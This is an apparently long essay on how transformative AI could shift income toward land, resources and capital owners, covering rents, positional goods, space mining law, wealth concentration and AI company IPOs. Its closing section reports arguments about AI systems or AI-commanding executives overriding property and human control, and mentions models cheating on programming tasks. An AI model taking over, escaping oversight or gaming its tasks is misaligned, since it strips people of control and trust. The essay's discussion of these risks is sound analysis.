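At first, an extra machine worker lowers wages and raises the return on capital, and existing workers, human and machine, lose exactly what capital owners gain. Wages can recover if people build more capital too. For example, ten workers with ten sets of tools have one set each, and so do ten people and ninety machines with a hundred sets. Human pay therefore need not fall, even though the human share of total income shrinks towards zero as machines multiply.

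The result changes if tools and machine workers multiply while the amount of land stays the same, because each of them then has less land to work with. Growth eventually slows, real wages fall, and landowners capture the gains. Even if wages held up, workers could lose because richer people would outbid them for homes near the centre, forcing them to live further out. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a tax on land cannot shrink its supply.

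Their result is about what happens eventually, and they give no date. It would take a long time if land and minerals are easy to economise on, and the best evidence on that is what landowners and mineral owners earn now.

### The 5% share

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, found that oil, gas, coal, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture together earn less than 5% of world income, a share that has shown no trend since 1970. In farming societies, land alone has earned more than 20% of income. Trammell and Patel use this low share to argue that natural resources won't rescue poor countries after automation. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, it would probably be a long time before they received more than 5% of the world's income.

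Since 1970, capital and labour have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish, but income has not shifted towards natural resources. If natural resources and other inputs were gross complements, it should have, so Eden and Kuruc infer that the two are on the boundary between complements and substitutes, where the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another. At σ = 1 each input's share of income stays the same however far the other outgrows it, and below 1 the scarcer input's share rises.

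Eden and Kuruc were studying populations of roughly today's size, and they caution against pushing the result far outside past experience. Transformative AI would do exactly that. Their equation can still show how much depends on σ. If R is the share of income that goes to resources, which they put at about 3% now, and everything else outgrows resources by a factor of g, then

**R/(1 − R) = (3/97) × g^(1/σ − 1)**

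The robot loop in the previous section multiplied hardware about 700-fold in 25 years. With g = 700, the share stays at 3% if σ is 1, but rises to 6% if σ is 0.9, 14% if σ is 0.8 and 96% if σ is 0.5.

Half a century of data isn't enough to tell the first three cases apart. If the ratio of everything else to resources had tripled since 1970, a σ of 0.8 would have raised their share from 3% to about 4%, and swings in fuel prices could easily hide a change that small. A σ of 0.5 looks less likely, since it would have raised the share to more than 8%.

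Other economists attribute the flat share to continued invention. They argue that energy is hard to replace in the short run, but high prices lead engineers to find ways of using less of it. That is encouraging if AI makes research cheap, though people would have to invent much faster to offset a 700-fold increase in machines.

### How soon land would run short

Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to approach 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but they think it may first stay low for a long time. How long depends mainly on how fast the machines multiply.

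The world uses about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.6 terawatts. A large solar farm produces around 10 watts per square metre of site, averaged over day and night. By a rough calculation that ignores storage, solar farms could therefore supply all the world's electricity from about 360,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Germany. That is a quarter of 1% of the world's land, which helps to explain why sunny land is so cheap today.

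If electricity use grew about 400-fold, the solar panels needed to supply it would cover all land, including Antarctica. That would take two centuries at 3% growth a year. At the robot loop's 30%, it would take 23 years, and doubling the panels' efficiency would add less than three. Rents would rise well before then, because developers would use up the flat, sunny and accessible sites first. So Trammell and Patel's "long time" is a safe guess if growth stays near its historical pace, but doubtful if robots build robots.

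Raw materials are probably less limiting than land. Mining empties a deposit but doesn't destroy the metal. Eden and Kuruc class lithium, like farmland, as a resource that use doesn't exhaust, provided people recycle nearly all of it. Fossil fuels run out, but they have substitutes. With enough energy and robot labour, people could also mine poor ores and old rubbish dumps, as farmers in Ricardo's theory move on to poorer soil. The owners of the richest deposits would then earn rent on the difference in quality.

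### Why a family house is a poor claim on land

Owning a home may be little comfort to someone who expects land to become valuable. Trammell and Patel point out that the median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at about $920 an acre.

A house on a fifth of an acre stands on ground that would cost $184 at the pasture price. The rest of the price is for the building, which wears out, and for being near jobs, schools and other people. If demand for solar and factory sites multiplied the price of bare land by 100, the pasture would be worth about $41 million. The ground under the house would be worth $18,400 as a factory site, and the family would have to move out to collect the money.

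Trammell and Patel think that nearness to other people will matter less in an automated economy. This seems right for the part of a home's price that pays for a short commute, since nobody would commute, but wrong for homes in places where people would live even if they had no job to go to. Eden and Kuruc leave urban land out of their total, arguing that people can build more cities, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the share is much higher with it included. But new cities would not add homes in the centre of Paris. Families who own homes in such places hold something that is scarce for reasons that have little to do with solar panels.

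### Beaches, city centres and rank

Fred Hirsch named these things positional goods in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. People value them because few can have them, so growth can't satisfy everyone's wish for them. They correspond to the relative needs that Keynes thought might be insatiable. Claassen (2009) separates Hirsch's positional goods into those people want as a mark of distinction, such as a rare watch, and those that get worse as more people use them, such as a quiet beach.

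In June 2026, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described some evidence for the first kind to Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Imas and colleagues asked people what they would pay, in real money, for an art print. When only one copy existed, people paid much more if an artist had made it than if an AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the artist's print fell a lot, while the price of the AI's print didn't change. Imas thinks the buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. Whether or not he is right about the reason, a machine that printed a million more copies of the artist's print would remove part of what people were paying for.

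The blogger Timothy Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but finds Hirsch too pessimistic. A good reason to agree with Lee is that people can start new resorts, universities and competitions, and someone who will never be a great violinist may be the best baker in town. But new rankings don't add places at the top of the old ones, and the people who care most about the Hamptons are unlikely to accept a substitute.

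Rank isn't property, since a chess champion can't sell the title. Sites are different because someone has to decide who lives on the seafront. The price of living there could rise or fall as other goods become cheap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that in a simple economy, the rent on a fixed good rises only if total spending on automated goods falls.

Suppose people earn $100 from sources other than land, plus the rent from land. They spend $60 on automated goods and split the rest evenly between land and everything else. In Song's model, the rent is then $40. Now suppose the price of automated goods falls to a tenth of what it was. If people buy three times as many, they spend $18 on them and the rent rises to $82. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend $90 and the rent falls to $10.

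History gives some support to the second case. Philip Trammell told Patel that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have expected automation to satisfy everyone's wish for yurts, yoghurt and horses, after which people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. However, Song's model leaves out the land that automated goods take up, so a boom in those goods could raise rents in the way Ricardo described.

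### Sale, lottery, queue and political allocation

Rising rents come from allocating land by sale, and a society could ration a seafront in other ways. The economist David Friedman writes in *Property Rights in Space* that sale has the advantage of tending to move a thing to whoever values it most, because that person will offer the most. This works well when people have similar means. If one bidder is a million times richer than another, the bids mostly reflect the difference in wealth.

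In Song's model, the share of a fixed good that each person uses is a weighted average of the share they own and their share of other purchasing power. With equal weights, someone with 9% of the land and 1% of other purchasing power would use 5% of the land and rent out the rest. So the starting distribution of land still affects how much each person uses, even when everyone is free to trade.

A lottery can allocate land without regard to wealth. In 1832 the state of Georgia raffled off land that it was taking from the Cherokee, and almost any white man who had lived in the state for a few years could enter. The draw was fair among eligible entrants but gave nothing to the Cherokee who lived on the land. Winners could sell, so this kind of lottery determines only who is paid first for the land. If winners can't sell, some of the prizes go to people who hardly want them.

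Queues favour whoever came early or has time to wait. In Stockholm, people often wait more than ten years for a rent-controlled flat in the centre, which is hard on newcomers and the young. People would give up less by waiting in person if nobody had a job, but robot owners could send their machines to stand in line. Registered waiting lists avoid that problem as long as officials can tell people from machines.

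Officials can also choose directly who gets a good, which lets them consider need but also friendship. Senior Soviet officials got the best country houses around Moscow without having to buy them. One way to limit officials' discretion is to give everyone the same number of points, which nobody can sell, and let people bid with them. Song finds that equal points are the best scheme only if everyone wants the good equally strongly, since otherwise people would gain by trading. In Song's simulations, sale does better when people with little income hold much of the land, and points do better when the people with high incomes also hold much of the land. Trammell and Patel forecast the second case. If they are right, the argument for rationing the best sites by something other than money will be stronger than it is now.

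All of these methods keep some people out. A town that runs a lottery for its beach has replaced private ownership with state ownership, and it still needs someone to turn away the people who lose.

### Whether the sea and space relieve the limit

Robots could put solar panels and factories where nobody lives, including at sea. But covering the oceans as well as the land would multiply the available surface by about 3.4, enough for less than five years of growth at 30% a year.

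The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for about another 80 years of growth at the same rate. Friedman thinks people are unlikely to run out of asteroids in any coming century. Getting equipment off the Earth is expensive, but he suggests that a small mining crew could build ships and habitats from the first asteroid and use them to reach the next. Resources from space would not increase the supply of particular places on Earth, such as seafront in the Hamptons.

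Friedman weighs gain against cost to see what would be worth owning in space. Empty space would not be, because it is vast and ships are small. The places worth owning include geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and which is already getting crowded. They also include the stable points L4 and L5, where a space station would stay put relative to the Earth and the moon. If panels ever surrounded the sun, an unshaded view of it would be scarce.

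The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main space powers have joined, bans "national appropriation" of the moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, occupying them or any other means. It doesn't address who owns material extracted from them. A 2015 American law gives US citizens ownership of any asteroid or other space resources they extract, but disclaims American sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters of these laws compare space mining with fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch.

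Critics reply that a right to remove everything valuable from a place is hard to tell apart from owning it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, under an international regime, but the United States, Russia and China never ratified it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives minerals on the deep seabed that status. The United States hasn't joined it either, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

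If these national laws stand, anyone will be able to use any place in space and own whatever they take from it. Krier blamed this combination for overhunting, and it gives everyone a reason to get there first. It would do little harm among millions of similar asteroids, but it could do more at the moon's south pole, where a few craters hold ice and a few ridges get sunlight nearly all the time. Friedman suggests that whoever lands on an asteroid might own it, much as with mining claims on Earth, but the treaty probably rules that out. He also cites an argument that American homesteaders wasted much of their land's value by settling it before it was worth farming, just to secure the claim.

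A company may not need a deed to control a site on the moon. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020 and dozens of countries have since joined, provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations. Signatories promise to respect these zones. A firm that kept its equipment running on the best ridge could hold an economic right to the site for decades without a legal one, as long as nobody stronger wanted it.

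## How ownership could concentrate when machines do the work

If chips, power plants and good sites still earn income once wages have gone, people's incomes will depend mostly on what they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel say he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy that runs without workers.

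### Why fortunes used to limit themselves

Owning most of something makes people rich only if that thing earns a lot. Two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. Piketty's argument therefore depends on capital's share of income rising, or at least holding steady, as rich people accumulate capital.

Trammell and Patel say that capital and labour have so far been gross complements. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and the worker's labour becomes more valuable.

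We can show the difference by replacing thinking with workers in the formula from the section on compute. The table gives the income of capital owners and of one worker as capital grows, with θ = −1 for complements and θ = 0.5 for substitutes.

| Capital | Capital income, complements | Wages, complements | Capital income, substitutes | Wages, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
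| 4 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 27.50 | 2.75 |

A hundredfold increase in capital leaves its owners with 91% of all income if capital and labor are substitutes, but nearly wipes out the owners' income if the two are complements. Workers' pay rises in both cases.

The evidence that capital and labour are complements is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Inventors have also mostly worked on saving labour, which makes sense if labour limits production. And if machines could already multiply without more workers, growth should have sped up, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

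The capital share appears to have risen lately, to as much as 44% in American business outside farming, but the rise is uncertain. Alex Imas told Patel that statisticians have changed their methods over the past few decades, and that one study using constant methods finds no fall in labour's share.

Full automation would remove the check, because robots don't need people to operate them. Trammell and Patel expect robots to stay useful as they multiply, so that capital's share of income approaches 100%. In their scenario, people might still have jobs and even high wages, but those wages would be a negligible part of a vast total income.

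### From unequal wages to unequal shares

The Gini coefficient of American incomes before redistribution is 0.42. For wealth it is 0.75, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

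Poorer families have much of their wealth in houses, which would earn little in an automated economy. Company shares would earn more, and rich households own most of them. Trammell and Patel put the Gini of share ownership well above 0.9. By their figures, the richest 1% of households owned 54% of publicly traded shares in 2023, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini would be 0.9, but the true figure is probably higher because holdings within the top 1% are very unequal.

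They suggest that if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini of perhaps 0.95. A society would have that Gini if 5% of its people split all the income equally and the rest got nothing.

### What would widen the gap further

Trammell and Patel think inequality would level off at a Gini of 0.95 if people behaved alike, but they don't expect people to. The share of income people save rises all the way up the income scale. Why richer people save more hardly matters for the forecast, because when nearly all income comes from investments, people who keep saving more than others will end up among the richest.

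Large investors also tend to earn more on each dollar. From 1980 to 2010 the biggest American university endowments had the highest returns, and Piketty credited their better managers and wider choice of investments. Good advice has a fixed cost. A $1 million research bill is 1% of a $100 million fund but 0.001% of a $100 billion fund.

Small savers also can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies, because new firms do much of their growing while they are private and owned only by founders, early employees and large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to companies whose value lies in secret technology, which outsiders can't judge unless the company publishes details that would help its rivals. They add that if a few people owned nearly everything, a company would have little reason to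 go public, because everyone else's savings would be too small to be worth the trouble.

Today the same process also creates new fortunes, which dilute old ones. An engineer with no inheritance can start a company and become richer than an heir. If AI systems started the companies instead, the systems' owners would collect the gains, and people without inherited wealth would lose this way of getting rich.

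Differences in how much risk people take would also concentrate ownership. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Under the Kelly rule, a person stakes 20% of their wealth each time, and their wealth grows by about 2% per bet. Someone who stakes half will typically lose about 3% per bet despite the good odds, and someone who stakes everything will be ruined within a few rounds. Trammell and Patel point out that even if everyone saves equally and can buy the same investments, people who invest roughly by this rule will eventually own almost everything.

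Inheritance would matter more if people no longer earned wages. Young people can now build savings from their pay even if they inherit nothing. In an automated economy, their wealth would depend on how much their parents owned and how much of it they passed on. Families already use trusts that pay heirs an income but stop them from spending the capital, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to make such commitments easier to keep. A family that did squander its fortune could hardly rebuild it without wages.

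Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because they have plenty of workers who become much more productive with imported machines and methods. Korinek and Stiglitz noted that this catch-up stops when machines replace the workers. To a first approximation, countries' incomes per person would then stay in proportion to the capital they started with.

### Fifty years of unequal growth

Small differences in growth matter a great deal over time. Suppose two groups each begin with $1 million. One group's wealth grows by 10% a year and the other's by 6%, whether because of better returns or more saving. After *t* years the faster group's share of the total is

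**1 / (1 + (1.06/1.10)^t)**

| Years | Faster group | Slower group | Faster group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 25 | $10.8 million | $4.3 million | 72% |
| 50 | $117 million | $18.4 million | 86% |
| 100 | $13.8 billion | $339 million | 98% |

The slower group is 18 times richer after 50 years, which would satisfy anyone who cares only about living standards but not someone who worries about who controls the robots.

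A four-point gap is large by past standards. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren 2026) reports that this share is the highest in Federal Reserve records, which begin in 1989. The share was about 23% in 1989, so the wealth of the top 1% has grown only about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than everybody else's. If that continued for 50 years, the top 1% would hold about 48%. With a four-point gap, they would hold 75%.

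The past gap also doesn't measure how fast old fortunes grew, because many of the people in today's top 1% were not there in 1989, and new founders raise the group's share when they join it. The gap is therefore a weak guide to how far the same families could pull ahead after automation. They might pull further ahead if high returns gave patient families more room to do so, or less far if better financial services gave everyone the same return.

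### Who owns the AI companies

Trammell and Patel complained in their essay that the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. That changed within a year, when SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, listed its shares on 12 June 2026. The shares opened at $150, which added about $180 billion to Musk's wealth in a day and took it past $1.1 trillion, according to *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026).

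Anthropic filed on 26 October to list its shares, which began trading in November. They closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it.

Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in both companies, which counts against the forecast that the best investments will stay private. Trammell himself told Patel in June that private firms make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies above a very small size, and he guessed that listing would get easier in the long run. But people who bought shares in November missed Anthropic's earlier growth, and those gains went to founders, employees and private investors. If future AI companies also list late, public markets will again offer ordinary savers a share of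 only the slower, later growth.

Buying the shares also gives investors little say over the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of its votes through a single special share, and Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one can outvote them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale.

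A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would run the company only once enough founders had left. Public shareholders thus have a right to income from Anthropic's machines, while a small group decides how to use them. Supporters can fairly argue that this protects long-term research from investors who want quick profits.

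Some of the new shareholders are Anthropic's suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Broadcom already supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance the payments for it, so it can earn from Anthropic as seller, lender and part-owner. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the filing. Much of whatever Anthropic earns will go to the owners of that hardware before shareholders are paid.

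OpenAI once had a rule that would have limited concentration directly. Its early investors could make at most 100 times their money, and the rest would have gone to a nonprofit. The blogger Scott Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be (*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Astral Codex Ten). OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company instead, and Microsoft held about 27%. The nonprofit's stake is worth far more to the public than the cap if investors would never have reached it, but much less if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income.

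### What households hold

The top 1% of American households hold nearly a third of household wealth and the bottom half hold 2.3%, according to Federal Reserve figures. Stock ownership is even more concentrated, with the richest 1% owning 88 times as much as the bottom half (Duprey, 2026, *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*).

*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) puts the top tenth's share of stocks held outside retirement accounts at 88%. Trammell and Patel's figure for 2023 is 93%. The difference might mean ownership is spreading slightly, but the two figures may not cover the same holdings. Leaving out retirement accounts also makes ownership look more unequal than it is, because most middle-income families keep their shares in those accounts.

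In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares, even counting retirement accounts. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* that 19.0% of families owned individual shares in 2025, down from 2022, though the typical holding among them rose 83% to $30,000. At a 5% return, a $30,000 holding pays $1,500 a year, about one-thirtieth of what a family with no wage would need to live modestly.

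US families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest, while the youngest families' wealth has fallen over the past three years (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026). Many young families expect to make up the difference from wages, but if transformative AI came soon, they would have to rely on bequests.

Income, unlike wealth, has not become more concentrated so far. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that the middle family's income rose by 7% after inflation while average income fell by 6%, because incomes dropped at the top. Income inequality therefore fell slightly during three years of very rapid progress in AI. However, the survey records the previous year's income, so it compares 2024 with 2021, when a booming market probably raised the incomes of people who sold shares.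 Trammell and Patel would expect these figures before full automation, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after it.

### Albrecht's objection that a rising share may stop

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but argues that going from 30% to 70% is much easier than going to 100%. Labour's share could reach zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people, leaving humans no comparative advantage in anything. Otherwise people would still earn something, and capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever for its share to approach 100%.

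That second route requires each additional machine to earn enough to be worth building. Savers want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and they also have to recover the value the machine loses, which it does quickly when next year's model is better. Albrecht points out that the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, each new machine must return at least 33%, however many already exist. If returns fell below that, because of a shortage of land, for example, accumulation would stop with the capital share at perhaps 70% or 80%.

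This is a good argument against treating 100% as inevitable, but obsolescence may matter less to it than he suggests. Suppose a chip costs $100 this year and an equally good one costs $70 next year. The owner has lost $30, but the old chip still does as much work as before, and $100 now buys 1.4 new ones. The stock of computing power can keep growing while its total value stays the same. Physical wear and diminishing returns are the two limits that would stop that growth.

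The same example is a problem for Trammell and Patel. Trammell told Patel that one robot might become 100 within a year while the price of robots fell just as fast. If the price falls faster than the number of robots rises, robot owners' share of income shrinks. Evidence from the chip market is mixed. H100 rental prices fell until 2025, but Patel said in June 2026 that they were higher than three years earlier because better models had made more valuable uses of the chips possible.

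Most of the increase in income concentration would happen even if capital's share of income rose only to 70%. Suppose the richest tenth own 88% of income-earning capital and receive 30% of wages. When capital gets 30% of income, they receive 47% of all income. At 70% they receive 71%, and at 100% they receive 88%. Albrecht's scenario still matters a great deal to everyone else, because they would keep a wage to live on and some bargaining power.

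His other objection concerns taxes on capital, which Trammell and Patel favour. Savers who insist on 5% after tax will pay for a machine that earns 5% if there is no tax. If a tax takes half the return, they will pay only for machines that earn 10%. Firms then have fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall, so workers bear a tax meant for the owners. The effect is stronger when machines replace workers easily and capital moves easily, as Trammell and Patel assume. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

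While most people still have jobs, this is the most persuasive criticism of their policy. It weakens as wages disappear, because a tax can't lower wages that nobody earns. The tax would then slow growth instead, and Trammell and Patel concede that this effect would be larger than it is today. The section on public funds covers whether and how to tax capital.

### Will people pay for other people?

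Imas thinks wages might survive because, in what he calls the relational sector, customers pay partly for the involvement of a human being. Software could handle a doctor's insurance forms and pharmacy calls, and patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis.

Trammell accepts that this could keep labour's share high. If people quickly got all the machine-made goods they wanted, those goods would become so cheap that most spending would go to work done by people. He also notes that no product is fully automated yet. When the whole supply chain is counted, capital earns only about half the value of computers and electronics.

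A simple sum shows what the argument needs. Let *h* be the fraction of consumer spending that ends up as pay for people, and *s* the fraction of all income that goes into investment. If machines do all the investment work, then

**labour share = h(1 − s)**

If people spend 75% of their consumption budgets on human services (*h*) and invest 20% of all income (*s*), workers get 60% of income, roughly what they get now. If people spend half of their budgets on human services and invest 60% of all income, workers get 20%. So even a strong taste for human services won't protect workers' share of income if the owners of most wealth would rather invest than consume.

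Patel suspects that some owners would keep reinvesting most of their wealth instead of spending it. He said that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta, which builds data centres. Imas replied that people usually get tired of accumulating and want admiration or comfort instead, and that lower returns would encourage them to spend. Imas could be right about most people and Patel could still be right, because his argument requires only a few exceptions. Their wealth would grow fastest because they spend least. Resolving the disagreement would require data on how spending on human services changes when alternatives become almost free, which Imas says nobody has.

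### Heirs, children and foundations

Past fortunes often shrank. Heirs spent them, foundations gave them away, and even careful families struggled to keep up with growth, because most of it came from a few companies that were easy to miss. Patel told Trammell and Imas that the Rockefellers' descendants might be trillionaires if the family could have bought the whole market through an index fund.

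Large families divide fortunes too. Scott Alexander describes a tycoon who has four children, each of whom has four more, so each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. If the fortune only keeps pace with the economy, each heir's share of the economy is a quarter of their parent's, however high returns are. But a fortune that outgrows others as in the example above triples relative to them in 30 years, which offsets most of that decline. Alexander doubts that dividing fortunes would change much, since some plutocrats would have thousands of children and others would not split their wealth at all.

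Alexander also disputes the idea that gaps would keep widening. He argues that if everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same return, and the distribution of wealth would freeze as it was when the machines took over. AI advice probably would remove much of the advantage that large investors get from better managers, but people would still differ in how much they save and how much risk they take. A frozen distribution would also leave the quarter of Americans with no wealth where they are unless a government stepped in, which he considers quite likely.

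American law requires foundations to spend more than other owners, at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning 30%. Longer lives would weaken the other limits on the concentration of wealth, since an owner who doesn't die never has to pass a fortune to someone less interested in growing it.

### Competition between the AI companies

Imas asked whether AI would be more like electricity or social media. Power companies supply everyone, but the big gains went to the people and firms that used the power. Social media also reached everyone, but its owners kept most of the profits. Trammell and Patel see a historical pattern closer to electricity. Railway users, for example, gained more than railway owners because cheap transport made the users' goods worth more.

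Patel hopes that free models will stay close enough behind the best ones to stop AI companies from charging much. That would spread the gains across every business that uses AI, so a saver who owned a little of the whole stock market would share in them. But Trammell pointed out that close rivals have less room to slow down for safety. He would rather have a clear leader whose shares were widely held.

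Competition among AI companies is a strong objection to the idea that a handful of founders will own the future economy, but a weak one to the broader forecast of concentrated ownership. Competition would shift profits from one set of shareholders to customers and other shareholders, and in an automated economy the customers with money to spend would mostly be shareholders too. The 42% of Americans who own no shares would benefit from lower prices only if they still had income from wages or transfers.

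### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq 100, which includes Nvidia, Microsoft and other large makers and owners of AI hardware, fell about 5% on 5 November 2026. That left it about 12% below its level in early October, according to market prices shown beside the articles by Beren and Duprey.

A stock market crash would cost the rich the most, since they own the most shares. The St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026) runs only to the second quarter, so it would miss any later crash. The effect on the top 1%'s portion of wealth would probably be small, though. If shares make up a third of household wealth and the top 1% own half of them, a 12% fall in every share price would reduce the group's portion of all wealth from 32.5% to about 31.8%.

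Some of the largest fortunes could shrink much more. Musk's is almost all in two companies, and investors who bought Anthropic at the top of the market could lose most of their money. Such losses are ordinary turnover among the wealthy, and they happen while the companies still depend on outside funding.

Share prices are also a poor guide to who would receive the income after full automation. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise but note that prices might not. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 when the interest rate is 5%. If the dividend doubled to $10 and the interest rate rose to 15%, the share would be worth only $67, even though it paid its owner twice as much. Anyone who had to sell at that point to pay the rent would lose the $10 a year to a buyer with money to spare.

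## Whether the strongest party would respect ownership

Whoever buys that share collects its $10 a year only while somebody can make the company pay. Today a court can, because the police enforce its orders. Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes this will stay true for generations, even after companies have built machines that could outwit the courts and overpower the police. If those machines, or the people who command them, ignored the share register, it would hardly matter who had saved the most.

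### The case that old titles will be void

A legal title does little to protect an owner from people the police cannot remove, as landowners in Buenos Aires found when families occupied their land. An AI that ran its own factories and drones would be far harder to remove than those families, and no legislature could make it pay compensation.

Mowshowitz quotes several people who find it strange to expect the strongest party to respect ownership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), compares relying on human property titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says ownership has a poor record of surviving changes as large as those transformative AI would bring.

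The danger could come from people too. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company had systems that obeyed only him. The board could vote to dismiss him, but he would not have to leave. The shareholders would be even weaker than the board, and would receive dividends only if he chose to pay them.

An AI might also acquire people's property legally, for example by persuading owners to sign contracts they didn't understand. Mowshowitz points out that if AIs could own capital, those told to seek the best returns would get them, and would end up owning nearly everything without violating anyone's property rights. Even an AI that wanted the best for people would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge.

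Mowshowitz thinks enormous fortunes are unsafe whether or not voters keep control. He expects voters to tax or confiscate such fortunes if they can. If voters lose control, he thinks whoever has taken over will decide what happens to the fortunes.

These arguments show that a strong enough party could ignore old property titles, but they are weaker evidence that it would. Most armies could seize their country's banks and factories, yet most never try. Whether the strongest party would ignore those titles depends on what it wants and what it would lose by taking everything.

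### Alexander's defence of continuity

Scott Alexander accepts that nobody will own anything if AI escapes human control, but he defends the survival of property as one of several possible outcomes. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve their users, obey the law and accept changes to the rules only through certain procedures. Alexander thinks the companies might get much stronger models to behave like conscientious remote employees too, because they would have little time to switch to another approach. Governments would then ask these AIs for advice, and existing money and shares would carry over into the new economy. The people in charge would be rich and fond of the existing order, and nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

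Alexander also doubts that a chief executive could take personal control. The executive would have to replace the company's safety researchers with loyal and highly skilled people, since a mistake could kill everyone, including the executive. The replacements would have to retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. The company would also need a lead big enough to defeat every other company and country combined. Alexander argues that an executive who can't stop safety researchers from leaving to found rival firms probably can't get them to betray the human race.

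A whole company, or a small committee of executives and officials, would be harder to stop than one executive, though. Critics also note that current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, which suggests that training hasn't made them care about the rules. Alexander replies that no existing method is reliable enough for superintelligence, and that if people survive, they will have made one of them work. That is a good reason to take his scenario seriously, but not a measure of how likely it is.

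Legal continuity would also protect owners less than they might hope. An AI that obeyed the law would help a government collect a 90% wealth tax as readily as it would help a landlord collect rent, so the safety of any fortune would depend on who controlled the legislature.

Alexander thinks lasting rule by rich owners is unlikely, though he gives no probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes it as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, he argues that most people would be comfortable even under such rule. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could keep today's living standards if donors and governments redistributed 1% of all wealth, or 0.0001% if the economy grew a millionfold. In the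 United States, about 2% of income already goes to charity and 25% to government redistribution.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the $25,000 holding is still honored and that the donors still control what they own. It addresses the fear of being poor under a working system of property. Alexander calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny group serious concerns, mainly because of their effects on freedom and democracy.

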